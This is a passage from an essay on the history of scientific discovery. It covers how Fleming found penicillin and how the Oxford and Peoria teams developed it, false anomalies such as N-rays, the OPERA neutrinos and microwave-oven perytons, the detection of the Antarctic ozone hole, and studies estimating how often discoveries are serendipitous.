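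The familiar story, in which Fleming found the plate on 3 September when he returned from his summer holiday, rests on what he and his colleagues said years later. Blake set out what is wrong with it in *The Penicillin Myth* (2025). Fleming's paper omits the culture medium, how long the plate had stood on the bench, and whether he had incubated it. His first notebook entry about penicillin is dated 30 October, almost two months after the supposed discovery. It describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mould first and then put several kinds of bacteria next to it.

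There is also a biological problem, because penicillin does little to a bacterial colony that is already large enough to see. A growing bacterium constantly cuts open and rebuilds its stiff outer wall. Penicillin disables the enzymes that do the rebuilding, so the wall weakens and the cell bursts. But most cells in a visible colony are dead or no longer growing. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin on fully grown staphylococci and saw no change. W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals directly onto colonies in 1965, with the same result. Others found that the mould would barely grow on a plate already covered with staphylococci.

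Fleming's result is easy to reproduce if the mould grows for several days before the bacteria are added, and the plate then looks just like his photograph. But no competent bacteriologist would knowingly spread bacteria on a plate that already had a large mould on it, and Fleming was an authority on staphylococci.

### How lucky was the plate?

Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department in 1928, took up the puzzle in 1964. He suggested that the mould and the bacteria reached the plate at about the same time and that cool weather held the bacteria back. Staphylococci grow fastest at 37 °C and barely grow at 12 °C, while the mould grows well at room temperature. Hare put both on a plate and left it on his bench at 16 to 18 °C. After three days the bacteria had formed only tiny colonies. The mould was 10 mm across by the fourth day, and by the end of the fifth the plate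 looked almost exactly like Fleming's. The method worked reliably as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days.

Hare then looked up the London temperatures for the summer of 1928. A heatwave ended on 28 July, around the time Fleming left for his holiday, and the maximum temperature went above 20 °C on only two of the next nine days. Hare's account therefore depends on three pieces of luck: the right mould landed on the plate, Fleming did not incubate it, and the weather turned cool. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019) quotes a passage in which Fleming's biographer, Gwyn Macfarlane, counted seven chance events. They include Fleming throwing the plate into a tray of disinfectant, where it happened to stay dry, and picking it out again to show a visitor.

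Some of these chances were probably not very small. Gerberi (2024), in *Alexander Fleming*, writes that Fleming left the plates out deliberately, to see what a long stay at room temperature did to the bacteria. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If one plate in 1,000 picks up the right mould in time, a bacteriologist forgets to incubate one plate in 50, and one summer holiday in ten starts with a cool enough week, multiplying these gives a single plate a chance of one in 500,000. If Fleming meant to leave the plates out, the chance rises to one in 10,000, and with ten plates on the bench it is about one in 1,000.

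The mould may not have been rare in the laboratory either. C. J. La Touche, who studied moulds from the homes of people with asthma, worked on the floor below without the hoods that would have kept spores out of the air. Both laboratories opened onto the same staircase. Fleming wrote that this mould was "not uncommon in the air of the laboratory". Blake compares the luck in Hare's account to picking the winning Powerball numbers three times in a row. Taken literally, that is a chance of about one in 10²⁵, far smaller than for anything in Hare's account.

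A recent experiment supports the biology in Hare's explanation. In *Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp*, Ichikawa and Ishibashi (2026) describe making a plate like Fleming's to show to pharmacy students. They spread staphylococci on a plate and put the mould in the middle once the surface had dried. After five days at 20 °C, the mould had a clear zone around it, with dissolving colonies at the edge. Zones also formed at 22 and 25 °C but were smaller, so a slightly warmer room might not have ruined the effect. However, they used a large lump of mould, sometimes with penicillin already in the medium around it. Smaller amounts gave smaller zones, and a stray spore is a much weaker start. The experiment shows that such a plate can form when the two organisms arrive together, but not how often this would happen by accident.

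The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein proposed a different history in 1989. Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, an enzyme in tears, mucus and egg white that dissolves some bacteria. Between 1922 and 1928 his team looked for it in almost anything they could get, including earthworm slime, flowers, and the tears of fifty species from London Zoo. Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming was testing moulds for lysozyme too. On this account, he picked up a contaminating mould, found that it weakly affected a bacterium sensitive to lysozyme, and didn't bother to write this down. He then ran a fuller test that included staphylococci, which resist lysozyme. To his surprise, they failed to grow near the mould, and he recorded this result on 30 October. The photograph in the paper would then be an illustration he made later by growing the mould first.

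This removes the need for a cool August, a forgotten incubator or an exact order of arrival. The chance of success depends instead on how many moulds Fleming tested and what share of moulds make penicillin. His paper gives a rough idea of that share, because he later tested eight strains of *Penicillium* and one was active. If one strain in eight is active, testing eight gives about a 66% chance of finding at least one, and testing 20 gives about a 93% chance. These estimates are probably too high, because the active strain looked identical to the original and may have been the same mould drifting around the building.

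Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's account because it is simpler and explains the two-month gap. It assumes that Fleming and his colleagues misremembered which plate they saw in September, but they were looking back some 15 years. Cafini and Alou (2006), in *30 de octubre de 1928, una fecha clave en el diario*, say that Fleming chose the journal for his penicillin paper because his lysozyme papers had also been about a search for antibacterial substances. This makes the link between the two projects more plausible, though he could equally have seen that link after an accident.

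Root-Bernstein's account could be tested by checking whether Fleming's notebooks record other searches for lysozyme in September and October 1928. In a reply to a reader at Asimov Press, Blake said that he had not been able to see the notebooks and had relied on Hare's and Root-Bernstein's books. Hare remarked that Fleming cared more about doing experiments than recording them, so a lack of such entries would not disprove the account. Until someone checks, it is a plausible reconstruction with little direct evidence.

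### Who noticed, and who had noticed before

Fleming had seen something similar in 1921, when he discovered lysozyme after his own nasal mucus dissolved bacteria on a plate. His assistant then, Victor Allison, suspected that those bacteria were also a chance contaminant. When Fleming showed the mould plate to his former assistant Merlin Pryce, Pryce reportedly said that Fleming had discovered lysozyme the same way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fleming, Alexander*, lysozyme worked better on harmless airborne bacteria than on dangerous ones, and attempts to concentrate it failed. Fleming therefore had good reason to care about something that dissolved staphylococci.

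His colleagues had the same training in bacteriology but were not interested. Hare, who said he was in the laboratory that day, recalled that everyone glanced at the plate, took it for another of Fleming's curiosities and forgot about it. Fleming may have noticed anything unusual only on a second look, since in Macfarlane's account he had already thrown the plate away as uninteresting. Laboratories routinely discard contaminated plates, and a person or machine following that practice would have discarded this one.

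Many people had described moulds and bacteria competing before 1928, according to Foster and Raoult's *Early descriptions of antibiosis*. The physicist John Tyndall, studying airborne germs in the 1870s, saw that bacteria in his tubes of broth died or went dormant under a thick layer of *Penicillium*. He thought the mould was cutting off their air. In 1897 Ernest Duchesne, a French army medical student, reported in his thesis that some animals survived normally lethal injections of bacteria when he also injected *Penicillium*. In the 1920s André Gratia and Sara Dath in Brussels found a *Penicillium* that acted against anthrax bacteria. Their work drew little notice, and their samples were lost.

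Not all of them had discovered penicillin. Duchesne's bacteria included the typhoid bacillus, and Fleming found that penicillin had no effect on the typhoid group, so Duchesne was probably seeing some other substance. *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy* (Wainwright and Swan, 1986) adds that scientists then used the name *Penicillium glaucum* for almost any green *Penicillium*, and that some species make poisons. These precursors had recognized that moulds can harm bacteria, but unlike Fleming, they did not give later researchers a living mould and a way to measure the strength of what it made.

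### Why the work stalled

Fleming's paper contains much of the evidence needed to recognise penicillin as a drug. A good batch stopped staphylococci from growing even when diluted 800-fold. Injecting 20 millilitres into a rabbit's vein did no more harm than injecting plain broth, and penicillin did not damage white blood cells, as many antiseptics did. Fleming suggested applying it to infected areas or injecting it into them.

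He also had reasons for doubt. Penicillin lost most of its power within two weeks at room temperature. It took more than four and a half hours to kill all the staphylococci in a test tube, even at 30 or 40 times the strength needed to stop them growing. The use he demonstrated most thoroughly was isolating, in the laboratory, the bacterium that people then blamed for influenza. Penicillin suppresses many other throat bacteria but spares this one, so a few drops on a plate made the job much easier. He and a colleague tried this with swabs from 25 nurses.

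A drug for injection would have to be purer and more stable. Fleming was not a chemist and left this work to two young assistants, Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley. They failed to isolate penicillin, and both moved on to other jobs. According to AIM25's archive catalogue entry *Craddock, Stuart (1903-1972)*, Fleming also tried penicillin on Craddock's infected sinuses in January 1929, without success. The published paper made further work harder by listing penicillin as insoluble in ether. Craddock and Ridley had found that it dissolves in ether, which turned out to be useful for extracting it.

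Cecil Paine, a hospital pathologist in Sheffield who had been one of Fleming's students, showed that even the crude broth could treat some infections. In 1930 and early 1931 he helped treat eight patients with it. The three with infected beard follicles did not improve, but four of the five with eye infections recovered. Wainwright and Swan found the hospital notes for two of the patients, both babies. One, a boy with gonorrhoea in both eyes, had been in hospital for three months when doctors started penicillin on 25 November 1930. A week later his eyes were clean. Paine also treated a miner who had a stone fragment in his eye and a dangerous infection, and the man recovered his sight.

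Paine had no controls and only four recoveries, but the results clearly deserved a proper trial. He took a job in another hospital, turned to childbed fever and never published the results. He remembered describing the work in about 1932 to Howard Florey, the new professor of pathology at Sheffield and later the leader of the Oxford team, and getting no obvious reaction.

### The Oxford programme

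By 1939 Florey was running a pathology department at Oxford. Ernst Chain, a biochemist there, had found Fleming's paper, and the two chose three antibacterial substances from microbes to study, including penicillin. Chain later said that they had not considered medical use at the start, though Florey wrote in his funding application to the Rockefeller Foundation that the work might help in treatment. The mould was already at hand. Florey's predecessor had obtained a sample in 1930 for his research on viruses that attack bacteria, and a colleague had kept it alive after he lost interest.

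The work that followed was mostly trial and error. Norman Heatley, a biochemist who was good at building equipment, tried adding sugars, salts, alcohol and Marmite to the mould's food, but none of them produced more penicillin. Yeast did not raise the yield either, but it cut the growing time by a third. Because the mould needs air and grows on the surface, the team wanted wide, shallow containers, and hospital bedpans worked well. Heatley eventually ordered 500 similar ceramic vessels.

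He also solved the extraction problem. Penicillin moves from cold, acidified broth into ether, leaving many impurities behind. Shaking the ether with slightly alkaline water then moves the penicillin into the water. Chain froze this solution and dried it under a vacuum, which produced a stable brown powder.

In May 1940 the team injected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. *Howard Florey* recounts that by the next morning the four treated mice were alive and the four untreated mice were dead. If penicillin had no effect and four of the eight were going to die anyway, the chance of all four deaths falling in the untreated group would have been one in 70. The result was strong enough to justify larger trials, and the team published its findings in the *Lancet* that August.

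A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, so treating patients required far more of the drug. In February 1941 the team began injecting Albert Alexander, a policeman with abscesses all over his head who had already lost an eye. He improved within days. The doctors reused penicillin recovered from his urine, but the supply ran out, and he died on 15 March. His was the first treatment by injection. *Microbial Resistance Movements* calls it the first recorded use in a human being, which overlooks Paine's patients. The team then treated mainly children, because they need smaller doses. A second *Lancet* paper in August 1941 described the patients, and *The birth of the antibiotic era* dates modern antibiotic treatment from that paper.

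### Raising the yield

British companies had little capacity to spare in wartime, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States in June 1941. They went to a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in fermentation and was already looking for uses for corn steep liquor, a sticky by-product of making starch. There, Andrew Moyer added some of the liquor to the mould's food and replaced the usual sugar with lactose, which the mould digests slowly. The penicillin yield rose about tenfold.

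Next, the researchers looked for a better mould. Fleming's grew well only on the surface, while manufacturers wanted deep, stirred tanks with air pumped through them. The Peoria laboratory collected moulds from soil around the world, with the help of military aircrews, but the best one came from a rotting cantaloupe at a local market in 1943. Other laboratories damaged its spores with X-rays and ultraviolet light to create random mutants, grew them separately and kept those that made the most penicillin. The figures usually given are as follows, where a unit is about 0.6 millionths of a gram of pure penicillin.

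| Mould and method | Approximate yield (units per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| Fleming's strain, as first grown at Oxford | 2 |
| Fleming's strain with corn steep liquor and lactose | 20 |
| Cantaloupe strain | 100 |
| Best natural variant of the cantaloupe strain | 250 |
| Mutant selected after X-rays | 500 |
| Mutant selected after ultraviolet light | 900 |

The total gain was about 450-fold. The strains did not all grow under identical conditions, so part of the later improvement comes from better tanks and media. Ignoring losses during extraction, a patient's course of two million units would require 1,000 litres of broth at the first yield in the table and a little over two litres at the last.

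Pfizer opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944. American penicillin production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945. World output is now around 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes a year, according to *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology*.

### Accident and improvement

The accident gave Fleming a mould that made an unusually safe and powerful substance. The Oxford team began with his paper and a descendant of his mould, so the accident made more than a minor contribution to their work. But almost nobody benefited from the discovery for more than a decade. Gaynes (2017) points out in *The Discovery of Penicillin* that researchers in the Netherlands developed their own way of making penicillin during the war and were selling it in 1946. Once people knew such a drug was possible, a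 second group could develop it without repeating Fleming's luck.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the contaminated plate, but someone would probably have found penicillin or a substitute, perhaps years later. Other researchers had already seen moulds kill bacteria, and by the 1940s researchers were finding other antibiotics by deliberately screening soil microbes. If penicillin had been delayed, many more people would have died during the war.

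Paine's cases suggest that penicillin had some medical use before a large programme improved it. He brewed it in ordinary meat broth, and it seems to have worked on infections that he could reach with eye drops. For patients with such infections, the main obstacle was that nobody followed up a promising result. Treating an infection throughout the body would have taken hundreds of litres of Fleming's broth, so people had to work deliberately for years to raise the yield.

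The researchers raised the penicillin yield by ordinary steps. Moyer tried a cheap ingredient that his laboratory had in stock, and the strain researchers grew many variants and kept the best. They didn't need to understand how the mould made penicillin or design a better strain from theory. Each step was also easy to check, because they could measure the penicillin in a broth by seeing how far they could dilute it before bacteria grew.

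Each of these steps looks like mild optimization, since researchers only chose the best mould from a batch that nature or random damage had produced. Repeating the process is more powerful. Suppose researchers test 1,000 variants in each of three rounds, growing each new batch from the best mould of the last. They test only 3,000 moulds, but the winner may be one they would have been very unlikely to find among 3,000 variants of the original. The final strains made far more penicillin than any mould the Peoria laboratory had collected from nature.

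## Anomalies that were false and anomalies recognized late

Röntgen, Bell and Fleming each followed up an odd result and turned out to be right. Concluding from their stories that alertness and persistence lead to discovery may be survivorship bias, because other scientists were just as alert and persistent about results that turned out to be artefacts. To see what good recognition consists of, we need to compare the successes with those failures and with real discoveries that people were slow to accept.

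### N-rays

In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation. He had been studying X-rays with a tiny electric spark as his detector, and the spark brightened when he didn't think X-rays could be responsible. He called the new radiation N-rays, after Nancy. Physicists had discovered both X-rays and radioactivity within the previous eight years, so another kind of ray was not far-fetched.

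Other researchers soon reported N-rays from many sources, including the human body. By the usual count, about 120 scientists published some 300 papers on them within a few years. Most sat in a dark room and judged by eye whether a faint spark or glowing screen had become slightly brighter. Several leading physicists outside France, including Lord Kelvin, could not see the effect.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum and noting where a glowing strip brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. In a letter to *Nature*, he added that Blondlot claimed to locate features to a tenth of a millimetre in a beam 3 mm wide. Most physicists soon lost interest in N-rays.

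The many confirmations of N-rays were weak evidence because they all relied on observers who judged by eye and knew what they were supposed to see. Röntgen worried that he was deceiving himself, but his effect was visible from two metres away and he switched to photographic plates. Blondlot also took photographs, but the experimenter moved the plate by hand between exposures and knew which exposures were meant to show N-rays, so he could easily have made those slightly longer.

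### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to travel faster than light. CERN, near Geneva, sent them 730 km through the Earth's crust to OPERA's detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, a difference of one part in 40,000.

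The discrepancy was about six times the team's estimated uncertainty. Random error of the estimated size would produce a discrepancy that large less than once in a hundred million tries, but such calculations include only the errors that researchers have thought of. Penzias and Wilson's excess noise was only three and a half times its uncertainty, so the false anomaly was statistically much more significant than the real one.

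An observation from 1987 already gave reason to doubt the result. Astronomers had detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before its light arrived. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. This didn't settle the matter, because those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's.

Some physicists suspected a statistical error. CERN's pulses lasted about 10,000 nanoseconds, so the team had to work out the neutrinos' arrival time by fitting the overall pattern of detections to the shape of the pulses. To test this method, CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, and 20 neutrinos from these again appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the fitting as the cause, but not a clock error, because the detector still used the same clock.

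The main fault was a loose fibre-optic cable. It carried the time signal from GPS satellites to the detector's main clock and delayed it by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and the neutrinos seemed early. A second fault, in the clock itself, partly offset this error. To check, physicists compared the times at which OPERA and a neighbouring detector recorded the same particles from cosmic rays. The difference had shifted by about the expected amount in 2008 and shifted back at the end of 2011, when the team fixed the cable.

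Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, used a separate detector to time neutrinos from the same beam as OPERA and found no sign that they travelled faster than light. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011), based on 15,223 neutrino events, also reports no sign of this.

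### A radio burst and a microwave oven

The Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded both a real anomaly and a false one that closely resembled it. Its receiver has 13 beams, each pointing at a slightly different patch of sky. In 2001 astronomers used it to survey the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. McLaughlin, Lorimer and Bailes (2024) recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that they searched these recordings for single pulses after others had already searched them thoroughly for the regular pulses of pulsars.

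Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, reported a flash that lasted less than five milliseconds and was over 100 times stronger than their detection limit. Like a pulsar's signal, it arrived later at low frequencies than at high ones, by about a third of a second across the band. The delay closely matched the inverse-square dependence on frequency expected from gas in space. Astronomers express this delay as a dispersion measure, which measures the free electrons along the signal's path. This burst's was 375 in the usual units, and our own galaxy could account for only about 25. The source therefore seemed to be far outside our galaxy, perhaps as much as three billion light years away.

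The flash appeared in three neighbouring beams, as a strong source at one point in the sky should. But it did not recur in 90 hours of observation. *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts* (2022) adds that the survey should have contained many fainter bursts, perhaps dozens, for every one this bright. Lorimer and his colleagues found none and admitted this was puzzling.

Then *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins* (2010) reported 16 pulses from Parkes that had a similar sweep in frequency but clearly came from Earth. Astronomers called them perytons, after a mythical animal. Lorimer and colleagues had argued that a transmitter was very unlikely to imitate the effect of gas in space, but the perytons did imitate it. Many also had dispersion measures close to 400, near the burst's 375.

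The sweep had been the best evidence that the burst came from space, but it now counted for much less. *A search for dispersed radio bursts in archival Parkes Multibeam Pulsar Survey* (2012) mentions the suspicion that the Lorimer burst was terrestrial too. According to *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019), strong support for an origin in space came only in 2013, when another Parkes survey found four similar bursts. All four had dispersion measures above 500, the upper limit of the 2007 search, so that search could not have found them.

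Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, describe how they traced the false signals to their source. In December 2014 a monitor at the site began recording radio interference over a wide range of frequencies. The telescope picked up three perytons in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor showed emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, a band that microwave ovens use.

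The team heated mugs of water in the site's microwave ovens while the telescope was recording. The first test produced one peryton, but someone had been using the staff kitchen oven at the time. The second produced none. In the third, on 17 March 2015, they stopped the kitchen oven by opening its door instead of letting it finish, and three bright perytons appeared at exactly the moments they opened it. Opening the door lets out a brief burst of radio waves as the oven's microwave generator shuts down. This produces a peryton only about half the time, and only when the telescope's receiver is in direct view of the oven.

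| | Lorimer burst | Perytons |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | 3 of 13 | All 13 |
| Frequency sweep | Follows the law for gas in space closely | Follows it only roughly |
| Dispersion measure | 375 | Clustered around 200 and 400 |
| Local time | 5:50 am | Mostly office hours, peaking around lunch |
| Ovens | Dish blocked the view of the kitchen; visitors' centre closed | In direct view |

The visitors' centre oven was in view of the receiver when the Lorimer burst arrived, but the building was closed, and that oven makes perytons with dispersion measures of around 200. Petroff and colleagues concluded that the ovens could not have made the burst. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since recorded many hundreds more.

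Astronomers knew about the difference in beams from the start, but doubts lasted for years because a single burst cannot show whether such events cluster at lunchtime or at particular dispersion measures. They needed more examples to compare. Some false signals remain unexplained. The team attributed sixteen perytons that appeared within seven minutes in June 1998 to an oven switching itself on and off, but could not reproduce the effect. *Piggyback search for fast radio bursts using Nanshan 26m and Kunming 40m* (2019) describes a peryton in China that doesn't seem to have come from a microwave oven.

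### The ozone hole

Scientists at Halley, a British station in Antarctica, had been measuring the ozone overhead since 1956. Their instrument, a Dobson spectrophotometer, compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of these much more strongly than the other, so the ratio shows how much ozone the light has passed through. A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.

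Ozone over Halley in October fell from about 300 units in 1975 to under 200 in 1984 (McElroy, Salawitch and colleagues, 1986, *Reductions of Antarctic ozone due to synergistic interactions of chlorine and bromine*). Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the loss in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, and suggested that chlorine was destroying the ozone in the very cold polar air. The chlorine came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans.

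Jonathan Shanklin had noticed several years earlier that ozone levels were lower than a decade before. In the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, he recalls that he was preparing a display for an open day and expected to reassure visitors that spray cans were harmless by showing that the levels had not changed. His boss, Joseph Farman, thought the drop might be a one-off.

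Farman had reasons for this. Spring ozone over Antarctica varies a good deal depending on when the winter winds break up, so he expected a trend to show first in the quieter months of late summer and autumn. Theory also predicted that CFCs would first damage ozone high above the tropics. And Halley's readings had surprised scientists before. In spring 1956 they were about 150 units lower than Arctic measurements had suggested. According to the British Antarctic Survey, the scientists suspected a mistake or a faulty instrument until the same thing happened the next year. That time the cause was a natural difference between the two poles.

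Shanklin worked through a large backlog of readings and found that October ozone had kept falling. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Jon Shanklin* (1999), he describes taking a new spectrophotometer to Halley, running it beside the old one for two weeks, and finding that the two agreed. Farman still wanted proof that the instruments hadn't drifted, so in late 1984 he and Brian Gardiner reworked the readings taken directly from the Sun, which are the most reliable. Farman says in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999) that the evidence would have been confusing a year or two earlier. By the time he accepted it, the drop was clear without a statistical test.

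NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* teaches students the common story that NASA programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the Antarctic ozone hole only after the British announced it. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace this story and printed NASA's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In that reply, Richard McPeters, who led the ozone processing team, wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 units as doubtful but did not delete them. He blamed the myth on a colleague's wrong answer to a television interviewer.

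NASA was about nine months behind, so it processed the October 1983 data only in mid-1984. The team noticed a jump in flagged readings and ruled out a failing instrument. They then compared the satellite data with readings from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data they had. The station was reporting a normal 300 units, but its operators had used the wrong wavelengths and later withdrew the figures. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that new South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

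This account comes from NASA's own staff, though the conference abstract supports it. The common story is partly right. The software could not reliably calculate ozone levels far below 200 units, so it left the flagged readings out of its results until the team changed the software. Shanklin had also asked NASA in October 1983 whether its satellites could confirm his low values. His letter went to a centre that measured ozone with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it to the satellite team. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, RealClimate, 2017) attributes the delay more to poor communication than to software.

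The choice of cutoff also mattered, because a cutoff of 180 units catches an extreme reading but misses a slow fall from 300 to 200. Satellites had occasionally recorded values near 200 over Antarctica since 1970, so such readings did not look strange by themselves. Shanklin saw the decline because he compared recent years with much earlier ones.

### How researchers rule out artefacts

Repeating the measurement with the same clock reproduced OPERA's error, but using a separate detector with its own timing did not. Two spectrophotometers at Halley were unlikely to develop the same fault, particularly as one was new. But the second instrument can be the wrong one, as NASA found with the South Pole station, so researchers have to test both when two instruments disagree.

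Switching a suspected cause on and off is even more informative, when researchers can do it. Wood removed the prism and the supposed spectrum remained, while opening the oven door produced perytons on demand. A failed test is weaker evidence. If the Parkes team had stopped after two attempts, they might have ruled out the ovens, because they didn't yet know that the door mattered.

Researchers cannot switch off the sky or the ozone layer to check where an anomaly comes from, so they have to work out what else each ordinary explanation would predict. Penzias and Wilson did this when they tilted their antenna, and Bell did it when she timed her signal against the stars. Shanklin considered whether Halley's instrument was getting dirty, but dirt would also have changed its readings from a standard lamp. He could not blame careless observers either, because the station replaced its observers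 every two years and the decline in ozone continued. Pointing the instrument slightly away from the Sun changed the result by only a few units. Researchers can still fail to consider the right explanation, as OPERA did with its loose cable.

These checks take time, so laboratories investigate only results that seem surprising enough. Lowering that threshold catches more real anomalies but also more artefacts, because a bad cable and a new phenomenon both produce unexpected results, and the size of the deviation doesn't distinguish them. NASA's satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year. If one in 10,000 were faulty enough to trigger a flag, the team would have to check 5,000 false alarms a year, and a more sensitive cutoff would produce more.

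A second kind of evidence can separate anomalies that look equally surprising. At Parkes, the number of beams in which a signal appeared separated bursts from perytons much better than brightness did. That test also needs a threshold, because rejecting every signal that appeared in more than one beam would have removed the Lorimer burst along with the perytons.

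## How often discoveries are unexpected

Penicillin, X-rays and pulsars are famous partly because accidents played a role in their discovery, so they can't show how common such accidents are. Several researchers have tried to count, and their estimates range from about 6% to 70%, mostly because they counted different things. Some asked scientists what they remembered, some traced the origins of drugs or famous discoveries, and some checked whether papers departed from the subject of the grant that funded them.

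### What scientists report

*Current Contents*, a guide to new journal articles, used to publish short commentaries called Citation Classics, in which researchers described how their highly cited papers came about. In 1996 Campanario examined 205 of these commentaries, on papers from among the 400 most cited. In 17 of them, researchers mentioned some kind of serendipity. Ross and colleagues' lowest estimate, 8.3%, comes from this study. With so few cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%, allowing for random variation alone.

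Campanario also went back to the 17 original papers and found that only five explained the accident or gave enough hints to reconstruct it. Someone who had read only the papers would have counted five cases in 205, or 2.4%. The commentaries probably leave out some accidents too, since an author with only a few hundred words could have written about something else.

Highly cited papers are also an unrepresentative sample of discoveries. Many describe laboratory methods, such as Oliver Lowry's test for protein, and are cited often because thousands of people use those methods. People usually develop a method on purpose, so including these papers probably lowers the figure. Foster and Ellis point out that the Citation Classics results conflict with accounts of serendipity from philosophers of science, research anecdotes and studies of how people come across information. Some disagreement is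 to be expected, since people retell anecdotes because they are surprising.

Ross and colleagues also quote a rate of 17% from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers, citing a working paper by Herbert, Plume and colleagues (2022), *Tales of the Unexpected*. A sample that large has a random error of only one or two percentage points. The bigger problem is that Ross and colleagues call the 17% the rate of serendipitous discovery without saying whether it is a share of discoveries or of researchers. If every researcher had made ten discoveries, and 17% of researchers had made exactly one of theirs by serendipity, under 2% of all the discoveries would be serendipitous.

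### Where drugs came from

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, looked for stories of accidental discovery in three books and one paper on the history of drugs. They then compared the drugs in these stories with a database of 1,437 marketed small-molecule drugs and counted 84 of them, or 5.8%, as serendipitous. Of these, 31 began with an incident in a laboratory and 53 with an observation in patients, such as when someone in a trial of an antihistamine noticed that it prevented travel sickness.

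Another 263 drugs were chemical relatives of those 84 and treated the same conditions, bringing the total to 347 drugs, or 24.1%. For cancer drugs, the same method gives 13 originals and 18 relatives out of 88, or 35.2%. Ross and colleagues cite this paper for an estimate of 33%, which matches none of its figures.

The 24.1% measures how much of today's medicine descends from accidents, which is different from how often accidents happen. Penicillin has 21 relatives on the list, and chemists made most of them by deliberately modifying a known molecule. Penicillin, the sedative chlordiazepoxide and the antihistamine promethazine together account for 61 of the 263 relatives.

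But 5.8% understates the share of original discoveries that began with an accident, because the 1,437 drugs counted include many copies and variants. Removing only the 263 known relatives raises the share to 84 out of 1,174, or about 7%. If the planned drugs come in families as large as the accidental ones, about 24% of families began with an accident. So if the list of accidents is right, probably between 7% and 24% of original drugs began with one.

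That list may include too many drugs and also miss some. One of the books is called *Happy Accidents*, so its author was looking for such stories, while any drug that none of the four sources discusses is counted as planned. The list also includes imatinib, which chemists designed to block the protein that drives one kind of leukaemia. Doctors later used it against a stomach and bowel tumour driven by a similar protein, which was a sensible thing to try. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues call all 53 clinical discoveries "pseudoserendipitous", like Goodyear's accident with rubber. But Yaqub's scheme classes a drug that turned out to treat a different condition as Walpolian.

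### Major discoveries and new tools

*Predictable serendipity*, a study of more than 750 major discoveries, covers a much wider range of science. According to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about the study, the sample includes all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022. The rest come from textbooks and lists of the greatest scientists. *Predictable serendipity* found that about one in six of the discoveries, or roughly 125, had a reported serendipitous moment.

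This figure depends on whether anyone reported such a moment and on how the person classifying the discovery interpreted the report. X-rays are one of the study's examples of a discovery commonly labelled serendipitous, yet Glasser insisted that Röntgen's discovery was no accident. If a second person rejected a quarter of the 125 cases, the count would fall to about 94, or 12% of all the discoveries. If they instead kept all 125 and added one in 20 of the other discoveries, the count would rise to about 156, or 21%.

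Alexander Krauss's main claim in the study is that these surprises follow from using a powerful new tool for the first time. In a book on the same subject, he argues that a serendipitous breakthrough is impossible until the necessary tools exist. He also finds that tools that extend human vision lead to unexpected discoveries most often.

The microscope made the discovery of cells possible, but a discovery also requires someone to recognize what the tool shows. Suppose *n* laboratories have a tool and each independently has a small chance *r* per year of recognizing the effect. The average wait for the discovery is then about 1/(*nr*) years. Inventing the tool raises *n* from zero but does not determine *r*. With 100 laboratories, the average wait is one year if *r* is 1% and ten years if *r* is 0.1%.

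If new tools explained recognition as well as opportunity, discoveries should come soon after the first adequate record. Four of the cases described earlier give mixed results:

| Discovery | First adequate record | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Goodspeed and Jennings's plate, 1890 | 1895 | Nearly six years |
| Microwave background | McKellar's temperature, 1941 | 1965 | 24 years |
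| Pulsars | Bell's chart, August 1967 | Later that month | Weeks |
| Fast radio bursts | Parkes recording, 2001 | 2007 | Six years |

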